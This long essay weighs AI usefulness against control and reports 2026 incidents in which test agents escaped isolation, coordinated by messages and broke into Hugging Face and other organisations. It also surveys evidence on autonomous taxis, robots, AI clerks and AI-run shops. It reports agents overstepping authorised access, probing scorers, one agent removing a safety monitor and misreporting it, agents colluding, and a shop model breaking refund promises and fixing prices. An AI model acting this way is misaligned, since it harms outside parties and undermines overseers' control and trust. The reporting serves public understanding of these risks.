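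Narayanan and Kapoor cite driverless cars as evidence. Waymo introduced its cars cautiously and has the best safety results of the companies they compare. Cruise expanded more aggressively and lost its license to operate, and its owner then closed the business. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and Uber had to sell it. Waymo took the most care about control, and it also ended up with a highly autonomous product that carries passengers with nobody at the wheel.

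Four companies are too few to establish a general rule, and Waymo had other advantages, including a rich parent company. The conditions were also unusually favorable. A car crash happens in public, investigators can usually find out whose car it was, and a regulator can take away the license. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that without such pressure, companies have often competed by cutting safety, as American steamboat operators and meatpackers did in the 19th century. They exclude military AI from their analysis.

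Their optimism also assumes that AI won't become much more capable than people who use AI themselves. They predicted that it wouldn't be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues have since found that AI is more persuasive than expert humans. But the AI in their study was persuading people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity, which isn't clearly against anyone's interests, so the prediction hasn't really failed. If it does fail, an AI might talk its supervisors out of stopping it, and monitoring would protect people less.

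### Which jobs reward control

Control and usefulness increase together when errors show up quickly and the operator bears the loss. The owner of a warehouse robot that drops boxes notices the same day, and will pay more for one with better sensors and a reliable stop button. Most clerical work is similar. If a payment doesn't arrive, the supplier complains, and the company can usually correct the mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly right about such work, and their argument would apply to more jobs if the law made companies pay for harm to outsiders.

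Branwen's argument is strongest where delay is harmful. A stock trader who waits for approval loses the trade, and a commander may lose the battle. Circuit breakers work fairly well on a stock exchange because every trader has to stop at once, but nobody can halt both sides of a war.

The case for Mitchell and colleagues' caution is strongest when the damage would be severe or irreversible, or would fall on people who can't easily complain. Decisions about which drug to approve or whether to take a child from her parents usually leave time for an AI adviser to make a recommendation and a person to examine it. An agent's extra speed would matter little compared with the harm a mistake could do.

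On rlsj's list, the laborer and the assembly-line worker are the easiest to control, since an employer can fence off a machine and see what it makes. The clerk needs more care because its mistakes may affect strangers. The low-level manager is the hardest to control because the harm from its decisions can take years to appear. If it assigns too few people to maintenance, costs fall this month and the equipment breaks down in two years. By then, its employer may have put it in charge of more departments.

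## What AI agents did in 2026 when given more freedom

In 2026, AI companies let agents work for long periods on difficult tasks without a person approving each step, and some agents broke into computers that nobody had told them to access. The companies had trained the agents to be skilled and persistent, which made them more useful but harder to confine.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company set agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 tasks. Each task requires an agent to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked.

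OpenAI ran the agents on isolated virtual computers without internet access and didn't intend them to communicate with one another. The agents could install software through an internal service. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI left out safeguards that its customers' agents have and let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow.

Starting on July 8, agents found ways to leave one another messages and to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at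 most a few percent took part, but more than half of those that used the message board did.

OpenAI found in its technical investigation that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials for other internal systems. An internal prototype did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, took part. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to the tests. California says in its lawsuit that the cleanup occupied Hugging Face's entire security team for two weeks, according to HCC's *Californie klaagt OpenAI aan na reeks cyberincidenten met AI-agenten* (2026).

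### Why the agents attacked

Nobody ordered the attack, and the agents gained nothing from it. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Stuck agents looked for a way to cheat and soon worked out how to produce the flags.

However, the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained each flag. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on a search for solutions. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make this check, so the agents could have submitted their flags days earlier and passed.

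Models of this kind write out their reasoning before they act, so investigators could read what led up to each step. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" but kept considering it as a way to reach its goal. A second agent paused because the plan might harm a real company, then continued when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Some agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

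rlsj had proposed censorship to keep agitators away from the workers. In this case the agitators were other workers, many of them copies of the same model, and OpenAI had already tried to keep them from communicating.

### How people found out

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, six days after the break-in ended, and only because agents were by then breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI connected the two events the next day.

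OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on July 7, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

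OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time during those weeks. Like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, its leaders lacked the information they needed, although some of their staff had part of it. OpenAI already used software to monitor agents' reasoning elsewhere, but nobody had switched it on for these tests. The company has since tested that software and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

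OpenAI also stopped the agents in stages. It halted the active ExploitGym runs soon after the alarm and reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work with the prototype's family of models. On July 29 it found another version and shut that down too.

### Security tests that reached real companies

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during security tests. Anthropic had meant the models to attack practice targets, but faulty test environments let them reach real ones. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and dates the earliest test to April. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 systems. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) describes a fourth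 case, which Anthropic reported in September.

Meta had a similar accident. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) quotes Meta as saying that an outside testing firm had given a model internet access by mistake. The model exploited a weakness in a third-party service and changed another company's internal systems. Google also blamed a misconfigured test for its incident.

The closest thing to a rate of unauthorized action comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents took 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet across 10 of the institute's 122 test runs. That is about 8% of runs, but with so few runs, the true rate for these tests could plausibly be from 4% to 14%. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) names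 Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as models whose agents acted without authorization in security evaluations. The 8% doesn't carry over to office work, because an agent told to hack something is a poor guide to how an agent told to file invoices will behave.

### Trouble with office tasks

Some of OpenAI's training tasks were much closer to a clerk's job. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files stored online, but OpenAI had blocked its internet access, so the task was impossible. After trying for a long time, the agent attempted to break into the internal software service to get online, but failed.

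Another agent had to publish a post with a specified update time on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the computer and changed the time that way, and the training process rewarded it for succeeding. OpenAI later found that this kind of probing had become more common during one of the training runs behind the prototype.

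The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that agents from OpenAI's research had made test edits and had tried and failed to compromise a note-taking tool. The agents' heavy downloading also contributed to a partial outage in May, according to Cybernews' *Wikimedia uncovers unauthorized activity by OpenAI’s AI agents across its platforms*.

In June, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorized access to Australia's national health data portal, according to an announcement by Prime Minister Anthony Albanese reported in Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı* (2026). The report leaves out what the agents were working on, whether they saw anyone's records and how the access was discovered, so it is hard to say how serious the case was. It also describes a smaller but clearer harm, in which agents took 53 images that users had uploaded to ChatGPT and posted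 them on outside websites, where anyone with the link could see them. OpenAI couldn't warn the users because it had already removed the information connecting the images to their accounts.

### How often this happens in ordinary use

Almost all these cases come from research or testing, where OpenAI and other companies use unfinished models or deliberately leave safeguards off. The deletions involving Kiro and Replit happened during ordinary work, but those agents used access that people had given them.

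One case is more worrying because the agent was doing ordinary programming work. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache* relays a report from The Verge that a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a safety monitor while coding inside OpenAI and then gave a false account of what it had done. This is a single case, reported secondhand.

OpenAI tested its usual safeguards by rerunning ExploitGym with the instructions and software that its customers' agents have. It reported that these could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold, which suggests that a customer's agent is much safer than the ones that attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI was testing its own product and calls the experiments preliminary in its technical report, and the safeguards may help less in some cases.

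Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of AI agent incidents. OpenAI has warned more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity and is searching about 50 petabytes of data for more, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had made only 27 of these cases public. No court has tested that claim, and it doesn't mean that 80 attacks succeeded.

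An employer can learn little from a count of incidents without knowing how many tasks agents did. If there were 20,000 incidents in 20 million tasks, an AI clerk that processed 1,000 invoices a day would cross a limit about once a day. If there were 20,000 in 20 billion, the same clerk would cross one about every three years. The biggest gap in the public record is that it doesn't show which rate is closer for routine work.

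### What it cost to restore control

After the July break-in, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, according to Fortune (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning for models that OpenAI intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28, the company wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but didn't give a dollar figure.

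OpenAI paused training for a second time on September 20, after a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the run continue for another two hours before staff intervened. Training resumed on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

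During that second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its improved defenses. The agents escaped from isolated computers and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had found, and said that agents could not easily have reached the internet without its monitors noticing.

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models on stored copies of web pages, with no connection to the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports the company's view that training and most testing don't require a live connection, so the restriction may not make the models much less useful. Anthropic also began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet in October. In August, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments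 for several weeks. It isn't clear whether all of those environments are running again.

OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, OpenAI still cited Astra as an example of a model it was holding back, and acknowledged that its new safety requirements slow down releases.

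A few weeks without training and one missing product are a moderate loss for a company that keeps selling agents. It is less certain whether these sacrifices gave OpenAI enough control. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organizations hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

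### How much the test conditions explain

OpenAI calls the July break-in "an outlier scenario", in which impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents happened to coincide. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. The known damage from all the incidents is small compared with that from Robodebt or the CrowdStrike update. The companies were able to stop the agents once they understood what was happening, so the agents escaped only in the sense that they acted outside their limits.

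Bad test conditions gave the agents the opportunity, but they don't fully explain why the agents took it. A model in a misconfigured test may have mistaken a real company for a practice target, but the agents at Hugging Face recognized they were outside their task and carried on. An impossible task is a fault in a test but routine in an office, where files go missing and passwords expire every day. An employer needs a worker who asks for help when that happens.

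The claim that people detected the incidents is only partly reassuring, because the victim detected the most serious one. OpenAI was still finding earlier cases months later by searching old records. An agent that did more damage in its first few hours might leave investigators much less time.

In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). Nothing in the record comes close to that forecast. When several large American organizations had computer failures in November, some people suspected AI, but investigators pointed to ordinary technical faults.

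The strongest evidence for a conflict between usefulness and control is how agents behave when they get stuck. OpenAI found that its earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they hit a restriction, but a newer one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for a way around it. The newer model also found a significant improvement in a public contest for training small language models quickly.

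Most clerical work doesn't require that much persistence. OpenAI is now training models to recognize a broken task and stop or ask for clarification, and an AI clerk that did this reliably would be safer and better at the job. For example, it would send an invoice with a missing attachment to a person. But a research agent can't stop whenever a problem looks impossible, because some of the most valuable problems look that way until somebody solves them.

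## What autonomous laborers, clerks and managers can do now

An AI clerk that asks for help when an attachment is missing is still a poor clerk if it gets the other invoices wrong. An employer considering rlsj's workers would want to know how much they do alone, how often they fail and who deals with the failures. The best evidence comes from *deployments*, in which somebody relies on a system for ordinary work. A *demonstration* shows only that a system can do something at least once, usually in conditions its maker chose.

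### Driverless taxis

The best-documented autonomous laborers are driverless taxis. Waymo had about 4,000 driverless cars in October 2026 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, 2026). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses figures from California's regulator to show that they completed 1,528,823 rides in the state in September with nobody at the wheel, about 51,000 a day and 50% more than a year earlier.

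When a driverless car can't determine how to proceed, perhaps because something is blocking the street, it can contact a remote worker. The worker gives it information or suggests a way through, but the car still does the driving. Waymo's remote staff helped cars in California 161,824 times between July and September 2026, or about four times per 100 rides.

Answering these requests takes far less labor than driving. If each request kept someone busy for five minutes, they would add up to about 150 hours of work a day. The cars covered about 360,000 miles a day, which would take human drivers about 24,000 hours at an average of 15 miles per hour. On these assumptions, the remote staff work less than 1% of the hours that drivers would have, though Waymo also needs people to clean, charge and repair the cars.

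Average figures may not show a shortage of staff when many cars need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Many Waymo cars sent requests for staff to confirm that it was safe to cross. The replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

Hubbard also found that requests for help rise with the miles driven, whether or not anyone is on board. The cars drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger. Waymo reportedly wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, so it will need about five times as much remote help unless the cars come to need help less often.

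The cars had 201 collisions in those three months, or 6.0 per million miles. This rate is hard to compare with that of human drivers because the regulator counts any contact, however minor, and people seldom report minor collisions. Serious crashes are easier to compare. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) studied 56.7 million driverless miles and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads. The exact percentage is uncertain because serious crashes are rare, and Waymo was assessing its own product.

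Waymo passengers don't yet save money. The ride-comparison app Obi checked prices in the San Francisco area around the end of 2025 and found that an average Waymo ride cost $19.69, compared with $17.47 for Uber and $15.47 for Lyft. These prices are weak evidence of what Waymo spends on each ride.

Waymo's cars also have a narrower job than a human driver, because Waymo chooses where they operate and can withdraw them from roads they handle badly. It kept them off freeways for more than two months in 2026 and began gradually returning them at the end of July.

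### Robots in warehouses, factories and homes

Factories have used robots for decades. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.66 million industrial robots in use in 2024. A typical one welds or lifts the same part in the same place all day, and a technician comes when it stops.

Warehouse robots have to handle more variety. Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot. Many of these robots carry shelves to human workers, who pick out the goods, because moving across a flat floor is easier than grasping an unfamiliar object. Amazon says that Vulcan, a newer robot with a sense of touch, can handle about 75% of the types of items the company's warehouses stock. When Vulcan can't move an item, it signals for a person.

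A humanoid robot is shaped roughly like a person, so it could in principle work in any place designed for people, but humanoids have had very limited jobs. The American company Figure had robots at a BMW factory in South Carolina for about 11 months in 2025, placing metal parts on a fixture for welding. Figure says they loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, and that its target was to place more than 99% correctly. At that pace, a 1% error rate would mean about seven misplaced parts in a ten-hour shift.

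Another humanoid, Agility Robotics' Digit, moves plastic bins in a warehouse near Atlanta. By November 2025, after about 17 months of paid work there, Digit robots had moved 100,000 bins. That averages fewer than 300 per working day, which is a very small scale.

Language models may make robots more versatile. Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's announcement that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had controlled robots that solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap. The model also did better than most specialized systems on a test with a simulated two-armed robot. Anthropic had never explicitly trained it for some of these tasks. But these were demonstrations, and the robots may not succeed every time.

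Homes are harder for robots than factories. A factory owner can level the floor, fence off the robot and have every part arrive in the same position, while a home robot has to deal with loose rugs, pets, children and clothes that fall differently each time. If a factory robot repeats one movement a million times, its owner can afford to pay an engineer for months to perfect it. A household has hundreds of chores and does each only a few times a week, so its robot has to learn new ones at low cost.

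City streets fall in between. They are crowded and unpredictable, but they have maps, lanes and traffic rules, and a self-driving car can usually stop when its predictions are uncertain. Stopping isn't always safe for a household robot, which may be holding a pan of hot oil or may fall over when it loses power.

The Norwegian-American company 1X began taking orders for a household humanoid, Neo, in October 2025 at a price of $20,000. For chores that Neo hasn't learned, the company offers to have an employee control it remotely through a virtual-reality headset, which saves the customer some work but still relies on human labor. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter who tried Neo before the launch found that a person was controlling it in every task she saw.

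### Clerks given a whole project

Office work needs no body, so AI might be expected to do better at it. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) ran the hardest broad test of AI on such work in *Remote Labor Index*. They bought samples of past work from freelancers and selected 240 projects, such as a floor plan, an advertisement, a data analysis or a small video game. Each project includes the client's instructions, the files the freelancer received and the finished work. Freelancers took a median of 11.5 hours per project and a mean of 28.9 hours. The median cost was $200 and the mean was $632.60.

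An AI agent gets the same instructions and files. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide, by majority vote, whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, did acceptable work on 2.5% of projects, which would have earned it $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. The judges found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 35.7%, and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted an eight-minute one.

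The scores have since risen quickly. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 15.8%. By November 10, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 came next with 21.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%.

Part of the increase in scores came from better working conditions. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a limit of $30 per project in the early tests. By July 2026 the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. The agents also had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticized their drafts. An employer could provide all of this too, so the higher scores are fair.

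A failed attempt still costs money. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, well above the average price of a freelancer. With the same budget and Fable 5.2's success rate, the cost would be about $360. These figures are upper limits on what the agents would spend, since agents often use less than their budget, but the figures exclude the time a person needs to sort the good work from the bad.

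That sorting is hard to automate. When the Center for AI Safety had an AI judge the submissions, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, but human judges passed only 6.3%. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom and submitted that. The picture was supposed to come from a three-dimensional model, but the model was malformed, which a customer who looked only at the picture would have missed.

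In PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index* for September 2026, 36.6% of digital freelancers reported that clients had asked them to fix or finish something an AI had produced, and 28.7% reported requests to lower their rates because AI was cheaper. The sample included only 144 digital freelancers, so either figure could easily be several percentage points off.

The index is an imperfect guide to how well agents can do clerical work. Much of it consists of design, video and architecture, which few clerks do. The agents did best at editing audio, making simple images, writing reports, and finding and organizing data. The last two are closer to clerical work. But Mazeika and colleagues left out any project that required talking to a client or working in a team, as clerks do every day. The score could therefore understate what agents can do in some clerical jobs and overstate it in others.

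### Professional tasks with detailed instructions

AI looks much more capable in *GDPval*, a test by OpenAI (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The tasks came from professionals with an average of 14 years of experience and cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American output. Experts in each occupation compared an AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which.

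Claude Opus 4.1 led the first results with 47%, according to Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree*. OpenAI's count includes ties. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and 83% for GPT-5.4 the following March. But GPT-5.5, a newer model, passed on only 6.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

Differences in instructions explain some of this gap. OpenAI's tasks come with detailed specifications, whereas freelance clients often leave out details and expect the freelancer to infer them. OpenAI's tasks are also shorter, and many of them end in a document, the kind of output language models produce best. So an employer who can describe a task completely may get good work from a model that would fail at the same job with a vague request. But in many offices, writing that description is a good part of the work.

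A newer model isn't always better at clerical work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, runs its own version of OpenAI's test. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower on it than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so Sol's work would win about 56% of direct comparisons. Astra may have been finishing too early, since it took 24 steps per task and Sol took 45. On another test, of reasoning about professional documents, Astra met every requirement in 31% of attempts. Employers may care most about that kind of score, because one wrong figure can make a report useless.

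The research organization Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, though two of them ranked highest on its general index of AI ability (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Epoch AI's earlier *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) explained why test scores can mislead. Test tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so a system could do nearly all of them well and still be unable to do the whole job.

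It is less clear whether such systems improve gradually or in jumps. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 60,000 ratings from experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based tasks and found broad, continuous improvement, with little sign of sudden jumps. Gradual improvement could still produce the leap from 15.8% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, because the index gives no credit for work that is nearly acceptable. If many projects were just short of the standard, a modest improvement could carry them all over it. The change would still feel sudden to an employer, because an autonomous clerk saves little until its work is good enough and a great deal after that.

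### How long a task an agent can handle

METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It gives them tasks, mostly in programming, that skilled people have timed, and fits a curve showing how success becomes less likely as the tasks get longer. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task at which the curve predicts that it will succeed half the time. A simplified form of the curve is

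*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* determines how steeply success falls.

When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, its 50% horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. These figures make *b* about 0.58. If the same curve held for higher success rates, the model would reach 95% only on tasks of up to about two minutes, though METR's data aren't precise enough to support that extrapolation. Still, the curve shows how quickly the horizon shrinks when an employer wants fewer failures.

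Employers would not keep a clerk who got half their tasks wrong. A clerk who does ten separate tasks a day, with a 50% success rate on each, would have a day without errors about once in four years of work. At 80%, it would happen about once every nine working days, and at 99%, about nine days out of ten. A 50% success rate can still be useful if failures are easy to spot and fix, as when a programmer runs a test, sees that the code doesn't work and asks for another version.

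In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues used a stricter standard and reported that agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Horizons have continued to grow. In the spring of 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours" at a 50% success rate, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its collection contains too few tasks that long.

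Time horizons also don't carry over well to other kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety tried the same analysis on the Remote Labor Index and found that agents were no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken people longer. Transcribing a piece of music is quick for a trained musician, but current agents can't do it well. Yet they can take minutes to finish some illustrations and programs that would take a person hours. An employer therefore can't assume that a model with a 16-hour horizon in programming will manage a 20-minute task at the front desk.

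### Answering customers

Customer service is one of the few clerical jobs in which researchers have studied AI in daily use. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 support workers at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant read each chat and suggested replies, which the worker could use, edit or ignore. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least experienced workers gained about 30%, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

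This is good evidence that AI can help a clerk, but a person still approved every message. The Swedish payments company Klarna went further, announcing in early 2024 that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer chats, the equivalent of the work of 700 full-time employees. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, but kept the AI for routine questions.

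That division of labor makes sense if most customers ask the same few things. A request for a copy of a receipt is easy to recognize and satisfy. A customer whose payment has gone missing between two banks may have a problem that nobody has described before, and a wrong answer could cost her the money.

### Software that manages people

A low-level manager assigns work, sets schedules, judges performance and handles problems. Software already does much of this. In 2024 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 6,000 managers for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). It found that 90% of the American firms used at least one program to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The share averaged 79% across four European countries and was 40% in Japan.

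Such programs are usually much simpler than a language model. A ride-hailing app, for example, offers a ride to a nearby driver, records whether he accepts and adds up his ratings. It can do this thousands of times an hour without human approval because each decision is small and follows a fixed rule.

Decisions about discipline are a harder case. In 2019 *The Verge* reported on documents describing how Amazon tracked the speed of warehouse workers. Its system could generate warnings and dismissals for low productivity without a supervisor's input, though supervisors could override it. Amazon denied that it fired people automatically. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a complaint from drivers that Uber had cut off their accounts because its software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court concluded that their involvement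 was little more than symbolic.

It is hard to say how often these programs make mistakes, because a wrongly dismissed driver may never find out why, and the company has little reason to look for errors that cost it nothing. Most managers in the OECD's survey thought the software improved their decisions. But more than a quarter worried that they couldn't follow its logic, or that it was unclear who was responsible for a bad decision.

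These programs do parts of a manager's job within rules that people wrote, whereas an AI that runs a business first has to decide what to do.

### An AI shopkeeper

Anthropic tried this in its own office with Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI behaves when running a business. They gave a version of Claude called Claudius a small shop with a fridge of snacks, and told it to make a profit by stocking popular products. In the instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, they warned Claudius that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web, set prices and talk to customers on the company's messaging system, while people restocked the shelves.

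In the first trial, which lasted about a month in 2025, Claudius started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money* reports that Claudius sold goods below cost and gave too many discounts.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weekly losses largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic thinks making Claudius follow procedures was among its most effective changes.

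Anthropic had less success when it appointed another agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to enforce discipline. Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It cut the number of discounts by about 80% but tripled the number of refunds. Some nights, Cash and Claudius exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. The two agents used the same underlying model, so Cash shared many of Claudius's weaknesses and was poorly placed to correct them.

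The agents were also easy to fool. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to accept until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Anthropic suspects that many of these mistakes came from training the model to be helpful, which made it act like a friend to its customers.

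Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* pushed the shop much harder when Anthropic let them try it. In three weeks it lost hundreds of dollars and gave away a PlayStation. The reporters also staged a successful boardroom coup against the AI chief executive, according to the newspaper's account, carried by To Vima. Most customers of a real shop aren't trying to bankrupt it, but a few are enough to do it, and they can tell others how.

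Andon Labs also has a simulation, Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a vending machine for a year. Models have improved greatly at it. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to do whatever it took to maximize its balance, had turned $500 into about $8,000 on average, a record at the time. But it had promised customers refunds that it didn't pay, and had arranged with competing agents to keep prices high. Its predecessor, Claudius, had been too generous to customers. To prevent both problems, an employer would have to give a model much more detailed instructions than a human manager needs.

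### Shops and a café with human staff

In 2026, Andon Labs gave AI managers larger businesses with human employees. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and left the rest to an agent called Luna, Blooloop reported. Luna chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor. It also advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and decided whom to hire. Fortune (2026) describes the businesses as a team of agents, with a lead agent directing others that handle purchasing, logistics and messages to customers. Andon Labs has added protections for the human workers.

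Luna's stock includes word games, tote bags and books about AI. The title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) suggests that Luna sometimes misjudges how much to order.

The company's café in Stockholm had similar trouble. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that the café's AI manager, Mona, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff pointed this out, Mona suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. To keep fresh tomatoes from going to waste, Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

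None of these mistakes is expensive, and new human managers also order too much of things. But a person who has made a sandwich knows why canned tomatoes don't work in one. If the baristas had cooked whatever Mona bought, the café's first week would have gone very badly. Because they supplied the knowledge Mona lacked, the AI looks more capable than it was.

Newer models might do better. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes how the business professor Ethan Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn him $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties, wrote the first issues and drew up prices and a marketing plan. The research and planning were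 impressive, but the model would have to find and keep subscribers to show that it can run a business.

### Who notices the failure

Driverless taxis complete most rides without remote help. The best AI freelancer still fails on more than half its projects, though an AI clerk with a small set of well-described tasks can do far better. Nobody has measured a comparable failure rate for AI managers, because there are only a few of them, each trial has different conditions, and it can be hard to decide whether a strange purchase counts as a failure or as part of learning the job.

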